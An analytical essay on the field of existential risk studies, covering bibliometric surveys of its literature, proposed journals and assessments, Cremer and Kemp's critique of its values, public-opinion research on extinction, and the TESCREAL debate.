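*Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022), by Lalitha Sundaram, Matthijs Maas and SJ Beard, asks what the institutes should be trying to achieve. In brief, its questions are:

1. How can researchers choose which risks to prioritise?
2. Why put extreme technological risks ahead of other global problems, and what harm might the field itself do?
3. What are the different ways to study and manage these risks?
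4. How can the field pursue a coherent scientific approach?
5. How should it try to influence the world?
6. How diverse is it, and how would more diversity help?
7. How can it reflect on these questions, and communicate about them, as it grows?

Sundaram, Maas and Beard explore why people might answer these questions differently, without giving definitive answers themselves. Most of the questions depend at least partly on values, but researchers can measure how diverse the field is.

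### Mapping the literature

Jehn and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure the field as a whole. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437 documents. They grouped these into clusters by shared references, giving less weight to sources that many of the documents cited so that a few famous works would not dominate. They then discarded the clusters that a majority of the team judged irrelevant.

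The remaining 1,105 documents fell into ten clusters: foundations, artificial intelligence, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnologies. Output grew by an average of about 23% a year, from about 10 documents in 2010 to over 150 in 2023. Output dipped in 2020, perhaps because Covid-19 drew researchers to other work, but the pandemics cluster grew.

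About 60% of the publications came from authors in the United States and Britain. Germany, Australia and Canada also contributed substantially, and very few authors worked outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About 75% of authors were men, judging by a program that guesses gender from first names, a method too crude for individuals but adequate for a rough total. The ten most prolific authors were all men, which would happen only about 6% of the time if they were drawn at random from a field that is 75% male.

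About a quarter of each year's publications focused on AI, and nearly all the other clusters discussed it too. Nuclear war had no cluster of its own, and ecosystem collapse received little attention. Governments seem to have had different priorities, since Jehn and colleagues cite a search of the United Nations' digital library in which nuclear war accounted for 69% of the mentions of existential hazards.

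### What a keyword search misses

The search missed one of Jehn's own studies, on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, because neither term appears in it. People who study nuclear winter have used their own vocabulary for decades, so the absence of a nuclear cluster doesn't show that researchers neglect the subject. The search also missed newspaper articles, blogs and most posts on specialist forums. Only a small fraction of technical research on AI safety appears in traditional academic outlets.

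Adding the missing forum posts would raise AI's share above a quarter, while adding the missing work on nuclear war and climate would lower it. The figure therefore describes publications that use the field's own terms and is a poor guide to how much effort goes into each danger. Roughly half the documents in the results had no link to the main group, some because the catalogue's reference lists were incomplete. The team checked these by hand and discussed the relevant ones separately.

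An earlier project had used a much longer list of search terms. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, by Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, took most of its terms from the Stockholm foundation's bibliography and added others, such as "doomsday" and "end of the world". The team then asked volunteers to judge the results. By August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 publications, of which 2,313 had been marked as relevant by at least one person.

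The volunteers often disagreed about what belonged to the field. Among publications that at least two people had read and at least one had called relevant, agreement averaged 56%, where an even split counts as 50%. Agreement was highest for biotechnology, at 74%. Some of the criteria were also surprisingly narrow. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which hosts the bibliography, includes work on risks that could kill about 10 million people. But the paper's guidelines exclude geological evidence of past asteroid impacts, so they would leave out the crater studies that researchers use to estimate the risk of future impacts.

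Shackelford and colleagues used these judgements to train a neural network to identify relevant work from the first 200 words of its abstract. They tested it at three settings on abstracts that were not used in training. Estimates for 2,758 publications that nobody had yet read show that a setting that misses fewer relevant papers also lets through more irrelevant ones.

| Setting | Share of relevant papers it finds | Share of its selections that are relevant | Papers left for people to read |
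|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 50% | 243 |
| Medium | 75% | 33% | 696 |
| Broad | 96% | 24% | 1,258 |

Moving from the strict setting to the broad one means reading 1,015 more papers to find about 183 more relevant ones. That is worth doing for a review that must be complete, but not for a monthly reading list. The network learned from people who often disagreed about relevance, so the broad setting finds 96% of the papers they called relevant, which may not be 96% of all relevant papers.

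Shackelford and colleagues hope the bibliography will lead to a "Doomsday Database" of evidence on the probability and impact of every risk. They model it on a project that collects evidence about which conservation measures work. Conservationists can observe whether a measure has protected a species, whereas many entries in a doomsday database would be opinions. The database would still be useful if it recorded where each figure came from, because readers could see when several estimates come from the same source, such as the 2008 Oxford poll.

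### A journal, conferences and regular assessments

The field has no journal of its own. Jehn and colleagues found that *Futures* published much of the foundational work and *AI & Society* much of the work on AI, but neither covered the whole subject. They suggest a new journal that would charge neither readers nor authors. It would make research easier to find and give critics an obvious place to reply. But they acknowledge that the field may be too small for its own journal, and that an interdisciplinary field might do better to publish in other fields' journals and build connections there.

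The second argument is stronger. A quarterly journal with eight papers an issue would need 32 good papers a year, about a fifth of the field's recent output. If the best work on volcanoes went there, fewer volcanologists would see it, and they are the people most likely to notice a mistake. Jehn and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative, a curated collection of preprints (papers posted online before peer review) together with services that commission public reviews of them. That would make the work easy to find without stopping anyone from publishing it elsewhere.

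Existing conferences take place almost entirely in Britain and the United States. Jehn and colleagues want more of them, along with regional research centres and funding for people in other countries. Past meetings suggest that more conferences would be worth funding. *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, introduces a special issue of *Futures* in which many of the papers came from the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk. A conference can thus supply much of an issue of an established journal, with no need to start a new one. Holding the next few in Nairobi or São Paulo would also be a cheap way to find out whether distance and cost keep researchers there out of the field.

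The most ambitious proposal is for regular assessments like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research every several years. Jehn and colleagues credit that panel with establishing a scientific consensus and informing policy. Such assessments could bring together findings from the separate clusters and show governments where the evidence is weak. Existing efforts fall well short. RAND's US assessment is due for an update only once a decade, and the Stockholm foundation's latest report is 56 pages long.

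The climate panel has advantages that this field lacks. It can draw on measurements, competing models and a literature so large that its reviewers don't have to assess mainly their own work. Its member governments also approve its summaries, which gives the findings political weight. An attempt at consensus on the probability of extinction would either fail, as the 2022 forecasting tournament suggests, or hide the disagreement behind vague wording. It could also encourage the caution that Currie worries about, if funders treated the consensus as a list of approved topics.

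Assessments would be more useful on narrower questions for which there is evidence, such as how much food the world could grow after a volcanic eruption or nuclear war dimmed the sun. Jehn and colleagues found that a small group writes most of the field's papers on food security, so an assessment panel would need agronomists, climate modellers and grain traders from outside the field. The panel should publish their dissents alongside its conclusions.

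## The dispute over the field's values and who should set its agenda

Any panel that assessed catastrophic risks would have to decide which outcomes count as catastrophes and which risks are worth taking to avoid them. An agronomist can estimate how many people would starve if the sky darkened, but has no special expertise in whether a contented world without new technology has suffered a disaster. In 2021, two researchers in the field argued that a small group with unusual values had been answering such questions for everyone else.

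They were Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, call the field's founding outlook the "techno-utopian approach". Some researchers reject the name because "utopian" sounds derogatory and suggests more optimism about technology than they feel. The argument has five steps:

1. The founding approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that in some choices the effects on the far future should decide what we do.
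2. Few people hold these values.
3. The values shape the field's definitions and priorities.
4. They could be used to justify dangerous measures.
5. Researchers should therefore study extinction separately from this ethic and submit their policy proposals to democratic judgement.

### What the founding texts assume

Transhumanism is evident in Bostrom's 2002 paper, which defined three of its four classes of disaster by reference to posthumanity. He wrote that without technology our chances of avoiding existential risk would be nil, because never developing it would itself be an existential disaster.

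Total utilitarianism is less explicit. The 2012 paper adds up the value of future lives whenever they occur, but Bostrom presented this as a simplified version of one important class of moral theories and declined to settle which theory is right. He also noted unsolved problems with infinite values and very small probabilities. Still, he used the calculation to argue that reducing existential risk should dominate our decisions whenever we act out of impersonal concern for humankind. Readers can accept the definition of existential risk without this calculation, but the case for giving risk reduction that much priority depends on it.

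Cremer and Kemp accept that many publications use only parts of the approach. They call it an "ideal type", much as people speak of capitalism even though capitalist countries differ. This makes their description hard to refute, because they can treat anyone who rejects one of the three values as a variation on the type.

To show how influential the approach is, they report that Bostrom's two main papers had 1,046 citations by May 2021, while Liu and colleagues' paper on vulnerability had 24. They call the comparison imperfect. Bostrom's papers had been available for about 19 and 8 years, and Liu and colleagues' for about three. Per year, Bostrom's papers were still cited roughly 39 times each, about five times the rate of 8 for Liu and colleagues' paper, though the count includes papers that cite Bostrom to disagree with him.

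### How the public judges extinction

Cremer and Kemp's evidence that few people share these values is indirect. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. The second survey covered only members, and Cremer and Kemp say it is unknown how many other people would agree with the association.

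Experiments provide better evidence. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted Parfit's comparison of peace with two wars. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Participants who chose the second and third were judging extinction to be uniquely bad. The researchers randomly divided 1,251 British participants among five versions of the question, and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

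| Version | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile but do not die | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity, if it survives, goes on to a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The researchers also put the plain question to people who named existential risk as their most important cause, recruiting them through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 (86%) found extinction uniquely bad. The sample is small, but the gap between 86% and about 20% supports Cremer and Kemp's second premise more directly than the surveys they cite.

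Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term, and that more careful reflection might change their answers. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But the reminder covered only the future that extinction would prevent, and left out questions such as whether people who are never born lose anything. Even with this one-sided prompt, only about half of the British participants and fewer of the Americans agreed that extinction was uniquely bad.

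*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) examines how people rank extinction among other problems. In surveys of 185 and 251 Americans and 143 Chinese participants, 66–70% said extinction within a century would be bad, and 7–9% said it would be good. In the first American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. The median participant wanted to spend 11% of the world's income on reducing it, and guessed that current spending was 2%.

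Participants in the second American survey ranked extinction sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. They ranked it this low even though they did not think it almost impossible. The median estimate of its probability over the next century was 5% in both American surveys and 15% in China, while specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave 6%. When asked how likely extinction would have to be before it became the top priority, participants gave median answers of 30% in the United States and 40% in China.

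Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered how likely extinction had to be for them to make preventing it the top priority, from 20% to 9.5%, but did not change how they would divide resources between preventing extinction and addressing current problems. In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. The training did not make them more willing to prioritise preventing extinction, and their median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among those without it.

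The answers depend heavily on the format. Both experiments used a scale from −3 (strongly favouring current problems) to +3 (strongly favouring work on extinction). The untrained or unprompted groups averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second. Schubert and colleagues also found that Americans rated funding to prevent extinction as more important than funding for areas such as education and health care. The public seems to want more done about extinction, and *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, an earlier survey, found the same. It is much less clear where people would rank it among other priorities.

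### Values in the definitions and priorities

Bostrom's definitions put a contented civilisation whose technology stops advancing in the same category as extinction. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would classify it that way, and the case is good evidence for their third premise.

Ord tried to avoid such disputes by leaving humanity's "potential" undefined. In *The Precipice*, he proposed that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can protect humanity's potential without first deciding what it is. They add that Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but doesn't explain why someone who cares most about virtue or equality should agree. They grant that almost everyone wants to avoid a nuclear winter or a large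 asteroid strike. The need to define potential first therefore doesn't affect most work on extinction, and matters mainly for work on stagnation and dystopia.

People inside the field have made a similar point about its priorities. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, a talk hosted by the Oxford institute, Beckstead said the importance of reducing extinction risk is "highly sensitive" to ethical questions, beginning with whether it matters that people exist in the future.

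Cremer and Kemp are less convincing on why the field worries about AI. They argue that researchers often put AI ahead of climate change because nobody can yet rule out speculative stories about how AI might kill everyone. They also suspect that researchers are reluctant to stop AI because it is central to the techno-utopian vision, noting that the same researchers are more willing to restrict dangerous biology. The later campaign against mirror bacteria fits that contrast. But concern about AI extends well beyond people with this outlook. The tournament's superforecasters, few of whom had attended an effective altruism meetup, also gave AI the largest share of extra money and researchers.

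In *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which is part of the effective altruism movement, compares a poll with its own list of pressing problems. It calls some of the public's other concerns "off base", because it thinks climate change is unlikely to cause extinction and an asteroid impact even less likely. Experts may well be right to correct the public on such factual questions, but they have no similar authority over how much people today should sacrifice for the distant future.

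Cremer and Kemp also argue that the founding approach forces humanity to choose between developing dangerous technologies and failing to reach technological maturity, which the approach counts as an existential catastrophe. The founding texts do not support this, because they count only a *permanent* failure that way. In 2012 Bostrom wrote that even a delay of several million years would be "brief" compared with the time available. By that reasoning, a century's moratorium on a dangerous technology would be a negligible delay, and worthwhile if it made a good outcome slightly more likely.

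In 2002 Bostrom doubted bans on practical grounds, thinking that governments could probably not stop a technology with large commercial potential. He recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Cremer and Kemp ask how anyone could know years in advance which technologies will be dangerous, and why controlling the order in which they are developed would be easier than banning some of them. They cite a 1976 treaty on hostile weather modification as a successful ban. It followed American attempts to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War and seems to have curtailed further research. One treaty cannot show that bans would work on products that companies want to sell, but researchers can study whether bans work without first agreeing on the value of the far future.

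### Pre-emptive force and surveillance

In his 2002 paper's section on the use of force, Bostrom imagines that a laboratory has built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects atom by atom, and that other laboratories will soon have one too. With an assembler, making tiny self-copying robots that could destroy the biosphere is much easier than building a defence against them. Most countries agree to limit and monitor assemblers until a defence is ready, but a few refuse.

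Bostrom argued that other countries should first press the holdouts to join. If all persuasion failed, the other countries would have to use or threaten force, even against a country that had attacked nobody. He wrote that going ahead without enough regulation "must be interpreted as an act of aggression" because it would endanger everyone. The force should be no greater than necessary, and it might be right to compensate the people of the country attacked, many of whom would bear little or no blame.

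Cremer and Kemp quote the line about aggression but leave out the limits on force and the possible compensation. Those conditions make the passage less alarming, but they don't settle who decides that the danger is real. The 2002 section also has no safeguard against the unilateralist's curse, in which the state that most overestimates the danger may act alone if several are able to strike.

The argument for force does not depend on longtermism, since the robots would kill everyone now alive, but longtermism greatly lowers the level of risk that could justify an attack. Suppose a strike would kill a million people. If only the 8.2 billion people alive today count, the strike saves more lives than it takes, in expectation, when it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 8,200. If the 10<sup>16</sup> possible future lives in Bostrom's conservative estimate also count, a reduction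 of 1 in 10 billion is enough. No government can estimate risks that precisely, so a leader who reasoned this way could justify a strike on almost any suspicion. Most moral views include other objections to killing a million people, which a purely expected-value calculation leaves out.

Cremer and Kemp are also worried about surveillance as a protective measure. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered how humanity could survive a discovery that would destroy civilisation by default. One possibility was for everyone to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, monitored by officials who could send in the police. The argument was conditional, but the paper listed policy implications, and Bostrom repeated the argument in a magazine article and a TED talk. Cremer and Kemp reasonably conclude that he meant it as more than a thought experiment. Bostrom had also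 warned, in a note in his 2012 paper, that coordination strong enough to monitor the whole world would, without adequate safeguards, create its own existential risk of permanent totalitarian rule.

Cremer and Kemp give several examples of governments using fear to extend their powers. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the threat of sudden war became a reason to give the president sole authority to order a nuclear attack. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments had used more emergency powers, after controlling for the disaster's severity and size. The powers may have increased the death toll, or governments may have used more of them in disasters that were worse in ways the study did not measure.

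These examples show that leaders exploit threats, but Cremer and Kemp don't name any government that has used research on existential risk to justify emergency powers. Their fourth premise is therefore a plausible forecast based on loosely similar cases, like many of the forecasts they criticise.

### Can a minority set the agenda?

One defence of the field is that a minority can specialise without harming anyone. People unusually concerned about extinction will be overrepresented among those who study it, while people with other values will lead work on other problems. If every field had to reflect the world's values exactly, each group would lose influence over the subject it cared about most.

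That works for research whose harms fall mainly on the people who chose it, but not for worldwide surveillance or a pre-emptive war. Cremer and Kemp also point out that the field's influence has grown. The UN Secretary-General has used the concept of existential risk in a major report, and Boris Johnson referred to Ord's work when he was Britain's prime minister. But governments also hear from many other groups, so a group could dominate this small field and still be far from dominating policy.

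Another defence is that reducing existential risk is a priority on ordinary values too. The 2012 paper lists reasons that don't depend on utilitarianism. An existential catastrophe would frustrate many people's strongest preferences, end projects shared across generations, and break a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. Many religious people would also object to humans destroying God's creation. Bostrom added that people who want policy decided by democratic deliberation should also support the work, because most of the world's population would plausibly favour it after reflection, even if future people had no say.

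The surveys support a modest version of this claim. But Bostrom conceded that the degree of priority might vary substantially between moral theories. Cremer and Kemp dispute that degree, though they agree that many theories condemn extinction. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future births.

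Counting future people makes a large difference to the value of small reductions in risk. In Bostrom's example, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation, but only 82 if we count only people now alive. On ordinary values, there is a good case for measures that reduce the risk noticeably or cheaply, such as disease monitoring, but not for large sacrifices that reduce it by a minute amount.

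Another reply is that majority rule is unfair to future people, who cannot vote. Living voters may spend money on themselves and leave later generations with the danger, so having many longtermists in the field could partly make up for the missing votes. This argument depends on whether merely possible people have a claim on us, which is also disputed. Even if they do, nobody knows what they would want, and no election can remove researchers who represent them badly.

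### The TESCREAL critique

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader accusation. Torres once supported longtermism and co-wrote the history that divides the field into three waves. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope humanity will settle space and create new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and rationalists, in this sense, are a community that tries to reason better. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres came up with the term while Torres was curating a series of articles on eugenics.

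In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence rests on values rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They say that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and prejudice against disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build it, and lead to systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power. They also say that people in the movement use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because safety protocols can be developed for these.

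*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, describes the paper as explaining how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI. The critique therefore applies to catastrophic risk research only where that research overlaps with the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, and has little bearing on the study of volcanoes or crop failure. Cremer and Kemp make a narrower complaint about transhumanism, warning that human enhancement could create a genetic elite that rules everyone else.

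The origins of an idea are a reason to look for inherited prejudice, but they can't show whether the idea is true. Whether AI could cause a catastrophe doesn't depend on what the thinkers who influenced its builders believed. Showing that discriminatory attitudes persist requires evidence about how people and companies behave now.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the term helps outsiders notice assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, yet both believe that AI will strongly shape the future. Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. The objection seems right, because a label that covers both Yudkowsky and Andreessen is a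 poor guide to which policies a person will support.

Brennan also replies to the charge that these movements would sacrifice living people for a tiny chance of paradise. Philosophers discuss such cases because they are paradoxes, and often look for a way out of them. People who worry about AI mostly think the danger is likely and close, so their case for the work doesn't rest on one-in-a-billion odds. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, such as whether AI could cause extinction within 30 years, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Coleman and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, because the median American gave about the same probability of extinction as the tournament's specialists did, but Americans still ranked it sixth out of eight issues.

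Torres has criticised Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries developing AI, including those with nuclear weapons. Brennan responds that Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research, and asks how anyone could enforce one without threatening force. The bans that Cremer and Kemp favour raise the same question. Sanctions or export controls might be enough in some cases, but anyone proposing a worldwide ban has to say what should happen to a country that ignores it.

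### Proposed reforms and their results

Cremer and Kemp want to separate four kinds of work: estimating the risk of catastrophe, estimating the risk of extinction, asking how bad extinction would be, and asking which futures are worth having. The forecasting tournament had already separated the first two from the ethical questions, since participants gave probabilities without saying how much the outcomes mattered. This separation is useful and easy to make, and it made the forecasts comparable, but it cannot settle disagreements about facts. Specialists' estimates of extinction risk were still six times as high as superforecasters'.

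The most ambitious reform would send policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens before governments adopt them. Cremer and Kemp expect this to improve judgement as well as fairness, and cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse groups outperform groups of more able but similar people. This advantage depends on the members making different mistakes.

Hong and Page's model also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a better solution, but people with different values may disagree about this. In the tournament, a sample of educated members of the public was far less accurate on short-run questions than specialists or superforecasters. Citizens' assemblies therefore seem better suited to deciding which risks are worth taking than to estimating how large those risks are.

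Governments have tried citizens' assemblies on climate change. Cremer and Kemp report that these assemblies have recommended extensive policy changes, including laws against ecocide, the severe destruction of nature. In France, 150 citizens chosen by lot proposed such a law in 2020, and parliament passed a weaker version in 2021. The French case suggests that ordinary people can produce detailed and demanding proposals, but elected politicians still decide what becomes law. Cremer and Kemp cite no assembly on existential risk as a whole.

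Members of an assembly on that subject could not examine information too dangerous to publish. Whoever wrote their briefing could also influence their views. In Schubert and colleagues' British experiment, a short reminder about the long term more than doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. Organisers could reduce this influence by letting opponents write part of the briefing. Public caution has costs too, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that many people think citizens are too wary of nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

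Wider recruitment would bring other values into the research. Cremer and Kemp note that moral philosophers dominate the field's highest levels, and want more people with different beliefs and backgrounds. Jehn and colleagues later found that men in the United States and Britain still predominated, so the field had far to go, but their count does not show whether recruitment was improving. Nationality and gender are also imperfect guides to what people believe, so a funder that wanted a wider range of values would have to ask researchers about them directly.

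Diversifying the field's funding has been difficult. The FTX Future Fund collapsed within a year, and Coefficient Giving can add donors without changing who chooses the grants. Some critics want to break up the largest funding bodies, but a voluntary breakup would depend on the donors, who have little reason to give their money to people who don't share their aims. A donor might more readily let a panel from outside effective altruism choose a fixed share of its grants, and publish the results of those grants alongside the results of grants chosen by its own staff.
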